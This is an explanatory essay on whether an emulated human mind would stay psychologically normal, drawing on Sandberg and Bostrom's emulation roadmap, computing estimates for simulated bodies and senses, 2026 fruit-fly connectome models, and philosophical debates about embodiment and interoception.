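# How much simulated body and environment an emulated human mind needs to stay psychologically normal

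## What an emulated mind would be connected to

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular person's brain into software. A scanner would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and a computer would run a model of it accurate enough to behave as the original would have. Nobody has done this for a human. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, is the standard account of what it would take.

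*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines "emulation" more narrowly than "simulation". A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes behind them. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

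An emulated person, meaning the human mind that such a model would run, would also have habits and expectations formed over decades in a body, including the expectation of having arms on waking.

### Brain, body and surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom's system has three parts. The brain model simulates the brain, including its chemistry, and exchanges neural signals with the other parts. The body simulation models the body and its internal state. It turns motor signals into muscle contractions or direct movements and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulation models the body's surroundings and is the easiest place to bring in messages from the outside world. A robot could replace the simulated body and environment, but if computing power is scarce, the emulation may run slower than a living brain and be unable to keep up with physical events, whereas a virtual world can be slowed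 to match.

The spinal cord stores some learned movement, so a scan that stops at the neck would lose part of the person's control over their limbs. Sandberg and Bostrom think a generic model of the cord might adapt to the emulated brain, but perhaps only over months of subjective time, as in rehabilitation after a spinal injury, with the simulated body more or less paralysed meanwhile. The cord has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so scanning it too would add almost no work. The body also supplies hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases, most of which go unnoticed until they cause something like hunger or thirst, so a body simulation needs to include some chemistry as well as limbs.

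Suppose an emulated person reaches for a cup. The brain model produces a pattern of firing in the motor nerves of the shoulder, arm and hand. *Breaking the jar*, an essay on embodiment in The Transmitter, stresses that brains control muscles, and muscles generate the forces that move a body. The firing pattern doesn't specify where the elbow should go, so the body simulation converts it into force and works out how an arm of that weight and stiffness will move. The environment simulation checks whether the moving hand has met anything. When the fingers touch the cup, it calculates the contact forces and how far the cup slides. The body simulation then turns those forces into firing in the skin's touch receptors, and the new muscle lengths into firing in stretch receptors, while the eyes receive an updated view of the hand and the table. All of this returns to the brain model and shapes the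 next command, such as tightening the grip if the cup slips. This loop repeats many times before the cup leaves the table.

A fault anywhere in the loop can affect the person. An arm with too little simulated weight overshoots. If the picture arrives late, the person sees their hand slightly away from where they feel it.

### What the person would feel

Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving, based on signals from receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. The body simulation would generate these signals internally, since they describe the body. The vestibular sense is the inner ear's sense of balance, head rotation and acceleration. It should take less computation to simulate than most senses, because it depends on little more than the movement of fluid in three small canals and the pull of gravity on two organs beside them. Interoception is the sense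 of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger and temperature. For this, Sandberg and Bostrom propose fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones, enough for exertion and eating to have roughly the right effect on the brain.

Psychologists have separate names for some of the feelings that depend on these signals. Presence is the feeling of being in the place that a virtual environment depicts. Body ownership is the feeling that a body or limb is one's own, and agency is the feeling of causing one's own movements. In everyday life, a person can feel ownership without agency, or the reverse. When a doctor lifts your relaxed arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, but not that you are moving it. Someone steering a video game character feels in control of a body that doesn't feel like their own.

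Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for the simulated body and environment, adequate and convincing. An adequate body simulation gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, and an adequate environment gives it enough input for others to evaluate how it is working. A convincing body simulation feels nearly or wholly indistinguishable from the original body. A convincing environment is hard or impossible to tell from physical reality, though it only has to be plausible, not physically exact. In 2008 they thought that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life were probably adequate already, even though they offered only sight and sound. They estimated that a convincing environment would need a tiny fraction of the computing that the brain model would need.

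Neither "adequate" nor "convincing" is a standard of mental health. An emulation that answered every question while its mind slowly deteriorated would count as adequate, at least for a while. A convincing environment may be more than a healthy mind needs, since people wearing headsets know that the scene is artificial, and the knowledge alone does them no obvious harm. Sandberg and Bostrom guess that convincing environments might be necessary only where long-term mental well-being is at stake, and that a human might adapt to a merely adequate one but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. They do cite evidence that supplying far too little is dangerous, a 1966 paper on sensory and motor deprivation, and they take such deprivation to impair thinking and perception within days.

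### Four tests of normality

"Psychologically normal" is too vague to check as it stands. It covers at least four things, and for each the fair comparison is with the same person before the scan, not with an average human.

- Intact perception and reasoning: the person perceives, remembers, concentrates and solves problems about as well as before, without hallucinations or confusion.
- Stable mood: there are good and bad days, but no lasting slide into depression, anxiety or apathy.
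- An intact sense of self and reality: the body and its actions feel like the person's own, and events around them feel real enough to matter. Depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from one's own self, body or emotions, would be a failure here.
- Stable character and values: the person cares about the same people and causes, and changes no faster than people ordinarily do.

A setup may pass one of these and fail another. Someone in a bare virtual room with a text terminal might keep solving equations for weeks while growing steadily more miserable. Someone else might be cheerful and sharp, yet feel that their hands are not their own. A drift in values is probably the hardest failure to catch, because the person may sincerely report that all is well. A person's grip on reality should be judged by whether life in the room still feels like something that is happening to them, not by whether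 they believe the room is software, since that belief would be true.

### The technology in 2026

The closest thing so far to the full three-part system is a simulated fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes signals between this network and a simulated body.

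However, much of what the viewer sees comes from outside the network. Eon's engineers picked a few output neurons, used their activity to set the body's direction and speed, and chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The company described the simulated vision as "somewhat decorative". Learning, hormones and states such as hunger were largely missing.

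Eon's chief executive nevertheless announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script telling the fly to groom when it meets dust, feed when it meets sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to the fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

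Eon's brain map also stopped at the neck, so it left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two newer maps include it, one from a female fly and one from a male. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the female map in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* to run 172,433 model neurons in a virtual body, without training any of them. Their simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. It reached 18 percent when they shuffled the connections, keeping only the number and sign of each neuron's links.

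The wiring did not navigate alone. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the left with the smell on the right and turned the fly. The network contributed a single number, which set whether the fly turned towards the odour or away, and how strongly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and got a lower score, 22.8 sources out of 32. With the odour rule off, the fly found 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed by hand, the fly found 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with a shuffled one, and 24.8 with one that lacked the fly's centre for learning about smells. Minnick and colleagues had been open about the rule, and fixing the number had rescued their own damaged flies too. They also found that leg commands were nearly useless without sensory feedback, a result that does not depend on where the turning came from. When they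 replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position with its senses disconnected, it reached 2 percent of the sources. With its senses connected, it reached 94 percent from the same start.

*The cyborg fly*, which appeared on 25 November 2026, shows most clearly so far what wiring supplies and what engineers must add. Muñoz Arias ran both maps, each with about 160,000 neurons. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. The legs resisted a push, and this reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. In the male, a dark disc that grew as if approaching triggered the take-off signal. But neither fly could hold itself up or walk on six legs, and in free flight the body tipped over within a quarter of a second. Walking and stable flight needed added controllers, which the network could steer.

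Muñoz Arias offers several explanations. A count of synapses doesn't measure their strength, and the model lacks most of the brain's chemical modulation and its electrical synapses. The simulated body may also have contributed, because it damped its own rotation in about half a wingbeat, where real flies take about two, and that changes what a nervous system has to do to stay level. There would be the same sort of mismatch between an emulated human brain and a body with the wrong weight or stiffness. A body simulation whose controllers can already produce walking can also make a poor brain model look healthy, so fluent movement would be weak evidence that an emulated person was well.

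After the male fly connectome was released, amateurs posted demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He writes that getting such a loop to work in an intact connectome remains a research problem.

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as a fly. The main obstacle to emulating one is a lack of data, more than its size. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large computing clusters had approached human scale by 2025, though with much simplified neurons. But no method could yet record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and reconstructing the wiring cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion,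 and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model that its scientists hope to train on data they will collect over five years. Training a model to match recordings would not by itself make it an emulation, because it could match them without reproducing the processes that cause the brain's activity.

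Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed that emulated people could be trusted to do research on dangerous AI systems, because they would have the values of a known human being. They would deserve that trust only if their minds stayed sound.

There is no emulated person to study, so all the evidence on how much body and environment one would need to stay psychologically normal is by analogy. It comes from engineering estimates, philosophical arguments about minds and bodies, experiments that took away sensation or movement, patients who have lost signals from the body, clinical work on depersonalization, virtual reality, studies of which flaws people notice, and long stays in confined places.

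## Engineering estimates of the body and surroundings an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom separately estimated how much computing it would take to simulate the bones, muscles and senses. They gave their estimates in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which is the number of arithmetic steps a computer does each second. One TFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. They based the estimates mostly on existing graphics and biomechanics software, so the figures describe the computing needed for a realistic body and world. They had far less evidence about how much of that realism a mind needs.

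### Bones and muscles

Simulating the skeleton takes little computing power. By 2004 Ivancevic and Beagley had a human model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 degrees of freedom (the separate ways its joints can move), and it ran on an ordinary workstation.

Simulating soft muscle takes much more computation. In 2005 Teran, Sifakis and colleagues simulated 30 muscles of the upper limb by dividing the flesh into a million tetrahedra and calculating how they deformed. Each frame took 240 seconds on a single processor that could do a few billion operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied this by 20 to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles and arrived at about 100 TFLOPS. They don't give the frame rate, which affects the result. At 30 frames a second, the same calculation gives 144 TFLOPS if the processor did one billion operations a second, and 432 TFLOPS if it did three billion.

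An emulated person might not need most of this. Much of the 100 TFLOPS would go to accurately computing how flesh bulges, but the receptors in muscles and tendons respond to length and tension. A much simpler model, which treats each muscle as a line that pulls, can supply both.

Body simulators have improved since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues single out OpenSim, a biomechanics tool that models muscles and skeletons in detail, and MuJoCo, a physics engine whose robotics users care most about speed and reliable handling of contact. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews the simulated bodies researchers have built with such tools, from worms to humans. These bodies are often still rigid and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Modellers often have to guess how strongly each muscle or motor should respond to a command, because this is hard to measure. Fluids are also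 hard to simulate, so swimming would be harder to provide than walking.

How accurate the simulated body must be depends on the activity. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that plain cylinders may be enough for an animal's legs if the aim is to reproduce walking, but grooming may need an accurate body shape, and gripping may need accurate contact surfaces. By the same reasoning, a person's hands need more accurate modeling to pick up a cup than their legs need to walk to the table.

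A body has more muscles than joint movements, so many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement. OpenSim can start from a recorded movement and find the pattern that takes the least total activation. An emulation needs a simulator to do the reverse and calculate movement from muscle activity. If the simulator has the strength of one muscle wrong, the hand ends up in the wrong place.

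Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that simulations easily produce plausible-looking results, and so false confidence. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed two stricter checks. Researchers could connect a living animal to a simulated body and see whether the animal notices the difference. They could also record normal signals in the nerves and spinal cord and compare them with those the body model generates.

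### The senses

Vision takes more computation to simulate than any other sense. Sandberg and Bostrom take their figure from a 2006 estimate by McGuigan, who proposed a "graphics Turing test" for interactive images. By that estimate, redrawing a photorealistic scene 30 times a second would take 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS, using a method that traces many randomly chosen light paths as they bounce around the scene.

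Yet Sandberg and Bostrom's total for a convincing environment, covering all the senses, is only "several hundred TFLOPS". That leaves room for the lower vision figure at most. The mismatch arises because McGuigan's method draws the whole picture sharply, while the human eye resolves fine detail only in the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina. The software has the direction of the simulated eyes, so it could draw what falls on the fovea in full detail and the rest coarsely. Lighting methods that need less computation would save more. Sandberg and Bostrom don't calculate either saving, so their total is a judgement. It also leaves out the muscles.

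The sharp patch would have to keep up with the eyes, which jump from point to point. In a later interview with Gizmodo about bodies for uploaded minds, Sandberg stressed that people need to move their eyes to see. He thought that projecting patterns straight onto the visual cortex would not match how anyone experiences the world.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating sound in a space of 2 × 2 × 2 metres takes up to 16 TFLOPS. The method solves the equations for vibrating air throughout the room, so the computation needed rises with the volume, and a living room of 50 cubic metres would take about 100 TFLOPS. They expect shortcuts, such as tracing sound along rays, to reduce this. Simulating the sounds of colliding objects takes about half a billion operations a second for each point on a vibrating surface, or half a TFLOPS for a plate modelled with 1,000 points, though perceptual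 shortcuts also reduce this a lot.

There is no TFLOPS estimate for touch. The software would need to detect every contact, calculate the forces on the skin, and simulate the fine vibrations of a fingertip sliding over a surface. Realistic touch may require a thousand or more updates a second, compared with 30 for vision. Sandberg told Gizmodo that if objects don't vibrate in response to our actions, we lose much of our sense of what they are.

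The remaining skin senses look easier to simulate. Each object could have a temperature that activates receptors on contact, and excessive force or heat could trigger pain. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that simulating the pain of inflammation would be unnecessarily realistic. Balance would take very little computation.

Nobody had worked on simulated smell or taste for virtual reality by 2008, mainly because there were no devices to deliver them. An emulation would not need a device, and since human smell is slow and spatially coarse, a simple model of drifting air might do. It is harder to decide which molecules to include and how each would smell to a nose with about 350 kinds of working receptor. Taste uses only a handful of receptor types, but eating combines taste with smell and texture, so the software may need especially fine-grained physics for whatever is in the mouth, and food could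 be harder to simulate convincingly than a landscape. The estimate of "several hundred TFLOPS" for all the senses includes some senses for which Sandberg and Bostrom had no number.

### Chemistry, spinal cord and internal organs

Sandberg and Bostrom think it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need a model of the body's chemistry. The human body has around 2,000 to 2,500 small-molecule compounds, and the model would have to include at least those that pass from the blood into the brain. Tracking them should be relatively simple because their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, which is slow compared with the firing of neurons. The model would be more complex if it also had to include interactions between proteins, since there may be about 650,000 of those.

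Working out what to simulate could be harder than running the simulation. In the Gizmodo interview, Sandberg said that researchers can map which neurons have receptors for a given hormone, but that "the headache" is working out what affects its production. He also suspected that some of the body's routine maintenance contributes to what living feels like. A person whose glucose and oxygen were always ideal, and who never accumulated adenosine, which makes people tired, might feel different from how they felt before. He imagined an emulated person restoring the glucose peak after virtual meals because it went better with the simulated alcohol.

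Sandberg and Bostrom are firmer about the spinal cord, which they say an emulation would "likely" need. They cite evidence that its neurons learn, and that the networks for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hardwired. A generic cord might therefore leave the person nearly paralyzed for months. They doubt that this would threaten the person's identity, because people with spinal injuries don't lose theirs. But keeping one's identity through months of paralysis is a lower standard than staying well. Scanning the original cord would add so little work that there seems to be no good reason to take the risk.

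Sandberg and Bostrom leave a larger gap in their treatment of the internal organs. They mention stretch receptors in the lungs, blood oxygen, glucose, hormones, and the autonomic ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord that help regulate the organs. But they don't estimate the number of nerve fibres, the update rate or the computing power needed for the signals that reach the brain from the heart, stomach, gut or bladder.

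The other parts of their plan would not fill this gap. A chemistry model that works in steps of seconds would miss individual heartbeats. Scanning the spinal cord would not capture the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the cord. Simulators built for other purposes are little help so far. The only internal organ in the human models that Wang-Chen and Ramdya survey is an oesophagus, which its makers used to study movement disorders of the organ rather than what a person feels when swallowing.

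Sandberg did discuss these sensations in the Gizmodo interview. When people have butterflies in the stomach, he said, the feeling informs parts of the mind that "didn't get the memo" that they are nervous. Leaving out this feeling would change how it feels to be scared. That might sometimes be welcome, but bodily signals play a similar part in sexual arousal, which people may be less willing to lose. The article makes a related claim about facial expressions and mood, but later replications have cast doubt on it.

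Gut bacteria may also affect mood. Sandberg wasn't sure that they matter, and suggested that people change their own gut bacteria to find out before anyone is uploaded. But he saw no need for a mechanical simulation of "every inch of intestine" and thought that the spleen could probably be left out. These views are consistent because the brain receives only signals from an organ. A small program that produced a heartbeat, and sped it up with exertion and fear, might be enough. Sandberg offered no evidence on how accurate such signals would have to be.

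### The evidence on well-being

Sandberg and Bostrom write that the first emulations could do without some of the original senses and a natural-feeling body, as long as they had enough input and output to keep the brain working in the short term. They consider embodiment and communication important over longer periods, especially for human minds, which is why they suggest a convincing environment.

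The evidence for this is thin. They cite only the 1966 deprivation study on the harm of going without a body and surroundings, and that study concerned effects within days. They cite no psychological evidence for the suggestion about convincing environments. The studies they mention alongside it are about how people judge images. One found that viewers tolerate surprisingly large distortions in the length of objects. None of this bears on how someone would fare after a year in a world with good sight and sound but no smell, or in a body with no heartbeat.

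Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues also give deprivation as a reason to think that a brain needs continuous interaction with a body, citing Sandberg and Bostrom as their source.

Sandberg and Bostrom had set themselves a higher standard by adopting Nick Szabo's idea of "falsifiable design", under which anyone proposing an untried technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that could test them. Their list of main uncertainties covers the level of detail, scanning, the choice of animals and the timing of investment, but not whether a person would stay well in a body that takes little computation to simulate. When they describe the workshop behind the roadmap, they name fields including neuroscience, computing and nanotechnology, but not psychology or psychiatry. Their view on well-being is an informed guess, and they word it tentatively.

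### A generic body or a copy of the original

Engineers could give an emulated person a standard body, perhaps adjusted for height and sex, or try to copy the person's original body. Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides without choosing between them.

One reason to copy a person's own body is that, through years of practice, the brain and spinal cord tune skills and reflexes to limbs of a particular length, weight and strength. Those skills might be useless in a different body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that individuals differ in how their muscles share a load, and describe models that researchers fit to one patient's scans or muscle recordings. A second reason is that hormones and metabolites constantly influence the brain, so a person's usual temperament and drives may depend on the particular mixture their own body supplies.

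Zanichelli and colleagues are stricter in their definitions than in this discussion. In their table of criteria, a "minimal brain emulation" covers the neurons of roughly the whole body, which would include the spinal cord and the nerve cells of the gut.

Andy McKenzie writes about brain preservation, the practice of conserving a brain after death in the hope of later revival. In the essay *Embodied Brain*, McKenzie accepts that a brain could hardly function well without a body and surroundings, but argues that they needn't be the original ones. The argument depends on distinguishing states, such as a bad mood or a depressive episode, from traits, such as shyness or honesty, which last for years. Organs outside the brain affect states, but surgeons transplant hearts, livers and kidneys, and fit artificial cochleas, without any clear effect on memories or underlying personality. Cutting the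 spinal cord high in the neck blocks many of the signals between body and brain, but as far as McKenzie knows it doesn't erase old memories, apart from simple ones such as reflexes that the cord itself stores.

This is a reasonable argument about identity, but it doesn't settle whether the person would be well. In McKenzie's example, people whose thyroid stops producing hormone frequently become depressed or have trouble with their memory. Hormone tablets can help dramatically, and patients don't worry that they will turn them into someone else. This suggests that an emulated person would need a simulated thyroid, but a generic one would do. If the simulation always supplied too little hormone, any resulting depression would never end, even though it would still be a state in McKenzie's sense.

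The argument from movement seems weaker, at least for most people. Everyone adjusts to gaining or losing weight, although an emulated person would face the whole change at once. Sandberg told Gizmodo that new emulations would probably spend "an inordinate time fine tuning their bodies". A body without momentum, for example, would move too quickly to control. Someone who keeps reaching past cups can report it and have the arm adjusted. A slightly wrong hormone level is harder to correct, because the person may notice only that life has become duller and not blame the body. A professional violinist might still have good reason to want an exact copy of the original hands, and *Embodied Brain* allows for people who regard such parts of their body as essential to who they are.

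McKenzie also considers the objection that patients lose or replace one organ or nerve at a time, whereas an emulated person would have all of them replaced together. The brain may learn to use a new input partly by comparing it with familiar ones, and an emulated person would have no familiar inputs left. McKenzie answers that the brain's sensory and motor areas are laid out as maps. Neighbouring points on the retina, for instance, connect to neighbouring points in the visual cortex. Engineers who understood these maps could attach each new signal in the right place, so the brain would not have to work out the wiring from scratch. McKenzie thinks this leaves very little uncertainty, but concedes that no real case exists to check it against.

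The maps would help with vision, touch and movement. McKenzie does not describe one for the heart or the gut, and Sandberg and Bostrom had no estimate for those organs either. McKenzie also admits that much of the evidence from patients is people saying they still feel like themselves, which they have strong reasons to want to be true.

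## Philosophical and theoretical arguments that a mind depends on its body

Sandberg and Bostrom treat the body as a source of signals that software could supply instead. Some philosophers think the body does more than provide signals, and that a brain without one would have no experiences. If they are right, even a flawless simulated body might not be enough for an emulated mind to have experiences.

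### From a vat to a body

In an old thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerves to a supercomputer, which stimulates them exactly as the body used to. Philosophers mostly use this story to ask how anyone can know that they aren't such a brain, but it also relies on the assumption that the brain would have the same experiences in the vat as in a head. The neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson challenged this assumption by working out what the vat would have to do. They set out the physiology in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010) and the philosophical conclusions in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011).

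The vat first has to keep the brain alive. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. The supply has to vary, because blood flow to each patch of brain tissue rises and falls with the activity of its neurons. The brain also raises its own supply of glucose by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenalin and holding back insulin. Nobody outside could work out these needs in advance, because they change with the brain's activity, most of which the brain starts itself. So the vat needs a pump, a source of oxygen and working substitutes for several glands, and the brain has to be able to control them.

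The brain's constant monitoring and regulation of the body may do more than keep a person alive. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp both think it produces the basic feeling of being someone. If they are right, a vat that kept the neurons healthy but interrupted this two-way control would not preserve that feeling.

The vat would also have to supply sensations. For sight, it would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own commands to the eyes, without upsetting the chemistry that keeps the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably only way to do this is to give the brain "synthetic, not virtual" sense organs and muscles to control, meaning real physical ones.

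By this point the vat regulates itself together with the brain, senses its surroundings and moves about in them, so Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body rather than a vat. It need not be made of flesh, but its parts have to work together as a living body's do. They offer this as a null hypothesis, the view to hold until someone disproves it.

Their next step is more contentious. They argue that showing the body is inessential to experience would require removing it while holding everything in the brain constant. If anything that can hold the brain constant is itself a body, the thought experiment fails. They infer that scientists should look for the basis of consciousness in the whole organism, a position they call enactive. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach that goes through its usual motions outside the abdomen but digests nothing.

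Cosmelli and Thompson cite a ferret experiment to show how much the brain depends on the body's shape, but the experiment also suggests that part of the surrogate body could be virtual. Researchers used software to simulate adult ears and let infant ferrets hear through them. Changes in how the developing auditory cortex codes the location of sounds seemed to come entirely from changes in the ears and other structures outside the nervous system.

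### Damasio and Dennett on faking the signals

Damasio had considered the brain in a vat in his book *Descartes' Error*, in a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote. He suspected that the brain might have "some mind" if someone fed its cut nerves realistic signals, as if from a body. But the experimenter would then have built a substitute body, which would confirm that a normal mind needs body-like input. Damasio also doubted that the signals would match the variety of states a real body goes through when the brain reacts to what it judges good or bad.

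The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro finds this argument confused. If the signals match exactly, he sees no reason why the mind wouldn't be normal, and if they can't match, the thought experiment is impossible. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that inputs alone don't determine what a brain does. Tiny differences inside a brain grow, and most of its input results from its own activity, so two brains receiving the same stream of signals would soon behave differently. They think an exact match is probably impossible, but leave open whether a less exact match would be enough.

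An emulated person would hardly need an exact match to their original body's signals, since people stay sane even though their heartbeat varies from day to day. Damasio's doubt is more worrying if it concerns a simulated body that doesn't react to the person's mental state. For example, a recording of a healthy body would supply realistic signals, but the recorded heartbeat wouldn't speed up when the person was frightened.

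The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the problem of free exploration in the prelude to *Consciousness Explained* (1991). A brain in a vat can look or reach wherever it likes, and the computer that feeds it sensations must supply the right one each time. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, Dennett thought that even the fastest computer couldn't calculate the responses, and that there were too many possibilities to store beforehand. For example, a person who always has ten places to look next could make ten glances in ten billion different sequences.

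A simulation can avoid the problem of storing every possibility by calculating only the view that the person turns towards, as a video game does. Doing this fast enough is an engineering problem, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates suggest that it can be solved for sight and sound. Touch is probably the hardest sense to simulate for a person who explores freely.

### Whether the body is a cause or a component

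The philosopher Ned Block accepts that bodies cause experiences but holds that only the brain is part of what makes them up. He thinks that even a lone brain formed by a chance fluctuation of particles would have an experience if it were in the right state. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a lone set of neurons would fall apart before it could experience anything.

Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, also says that the machinery of experience is "probably" in the head. He compares the body to a television transmitter, which isn't part of the television even though its broadcast controls the picture from moment to moment.

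Clark doesn't think the vat thought experiment helps his own side. Suppose a brain has lost the area that detects motion, and the vat fills in for it. The person sees motion again, but this doesn't show that the missing area plays no part in normal vision. In the extreme case, a single neuron in a sufficiently elaborate vat would have a mental life, but nobody would conclude that thought depends on only one neuron. Similarly, a vat that does everything a body does can't show that bodies are inessential. Clark also rejects the argument from dreams, because even if some experiences don't need an active body, others might.

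His positive argument draws on some theories that a conscious experience requires distant groups of neurons to synchronize their firing to within milliseconds. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond too slowly to take part. They can influence the process, but it has to happen in the nervous system.

Thompson and Cosmelli reply to Clark that light gets through the eye much faster than the brain can build up a coordinated response to it. This is a fair reply about incoming light, but not about loops that pass through muscle. They also say that Clark explains the wrong thing. Fast synchrony might explain why someone sees red rather than green, but whether someone is awake and aware at all changes slowly, and the body could contribute to that. Clark's argument depends on theories of synchrony that may be false, so neither side has a decisive case.

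### What the two views imply for an emulation

Both sides allow that a brain may need body-like input to work normally. They disagree about whether a simulated body could ever be enough.

On the brain-only view, a simulated body can use any method that produces the right activity in the brain, so simulating one is a purely practical problem. Even if this view is right, an emulated person might not have experiences. Block's claim is about brains, and he has also questioned whether a system organized like a mind but made of something very different would feel anything.

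The enactive view is harder to apply. Cosmelli and Thompson require a body to regulate the flow of matter and energy through itself. Read literally, this rules out every simulated body, however detailed, because a simulation can track glucose levels but doesn't burn glucose. But they also say that a surrogate body only has to be organized like a human one, and a good simulation might meet that standard.

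In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that if the body and surroundings are part of what makes up a mind, the simulation should include them, along with the loops that connect them to the brain. A recording would fail because it would match the original on only one occasion and wouldn't respond if anything changed. In their view, anyone who still denies that the simulated person is conscious has to say which causal structure is missing and why it matters. They accept that an ordinary digital simulation may fail if the missing structure is metabolism itself. Their argument assumes that consciousness depends on a system's causal organization, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious.

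The first step of the vat argument is much weaker for an emulation because, as Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, an emulation needs no oxygen or nutrients. They still think an emulated person would need a body, human-like or not, because the brain systems for planning and judgement overlap too much with those for sensing and moving for anyone to separate them cleanly. This overlap is a good reason to expect trouble without any body, but it doesn't show how detailed the body must be.

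Linssen and Lemmens expect people to adapt to a new body "almost instantaneously" after training, as they do to a tool. That seems optimistic compared with the months of rehabilitation that Sandberg and Bostrom feared a generic spinal cord would require. Linssen and Lemmens themselves note that a human nervous system lacks the circuits that animals use to slither or fly.

The philosopher Alva Noë goes further and holds that seeing as humans do requires a humanlike body. On that view, a generic body might slightly change how everything looks. Clark (2008) doubts this in *Pressing the Flesh* because later processing in the brain could compensate for differences in the eyes or limbs. He suggests defining the body by what it does, such as being the place where sensing and deliberate action meet, a definition that a virtual body can satisfy.

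This dispute is mostly about whether an emulated person would be conscious, and it helps little in predicting whether a conscious one would stay mentally well. A theory of what the brain does with bodily signals is more useful for that.

### The predictive theory of interoception

According to the predictive theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and uses the difference between the predicted and actual signals, called the prediction error, to correct itself. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) applies this theory to signals from inside the body. *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self* (Sel, 2014) explains that the brain can reduce an error by changing either the prediction or the body. For example, if the brain predicts a fast pulse, reflexes can speed up the heart until the pulse matches the prediction.

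On this account, an emotion is the brain's best explanation of the body's state. *Emotion Beyond Bias* warns against a looser version in which emotions are prediction errors. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett emphasizes learned concepts, so a pounding heart might feel like fear on a cliff edge and excitement at a concert. Separate experiments have tested Damasio's related idea that bodily feelings guide decisions.

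Seth and colleagues extend the theory to the sense of self. They use "presence" to mean the feeling of being in the here and now, a broader meaning than the term has in virtual-reality research. According to *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, they propose that this feeling arises when the brain suppresses prediction errors about the body. If they are right, someone whose bodily signals never matched the brain's predictions might feel unreal, which is one reason to study interoception in depersonalization.

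The brain gives some signals more weight than others. The weight is the signal's precision, meaning how reliable the brain takes it to be. In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance. A standard way to combine an expectation with a signal is to average them, weighted by precision:

estimate = (expectation's weight × expected value + signal's weight × signalled value) ÷ (sum of the weights)

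Suppose an emulated person gets a fright. The brain expects a pulse of 110 beats a minute and gives this expectation a weight of 1. But the engineers fixed the simulated heartbeat at 60 to save effort, and the brain gives that signal a weight of 3. The brain's estimate of the pulse is then (1 × 110 + 3 × 60) ÷ 4, or 72.5. The person knows that something frightening has happened but barely feels the fear in their body.

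If the simulation sends no heartbeat signal, the signal's weight is 0 and the estimate stays at 110. This suggests that a frozen signal could be worse than a missing one, because it is false evidence that the body is calm. The brain also can't correct the mismatch by speeding up the heart, since the simulated heart doesn't respond. The nearest natural case may be autonomic failure, in which the nerves that adjust the heart and other organs stop working properly.

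The numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the weights. *Moving from isolation to integration*, published since 2025, proposes that bodily signals are often imprecise and that expectations may count for more than those signals, particularly at rest. With the weights reversed, the estimate would be 97.5, and the person would feel most of the fear. The brain might also learn to give less weight to a heartbeat that never changes.

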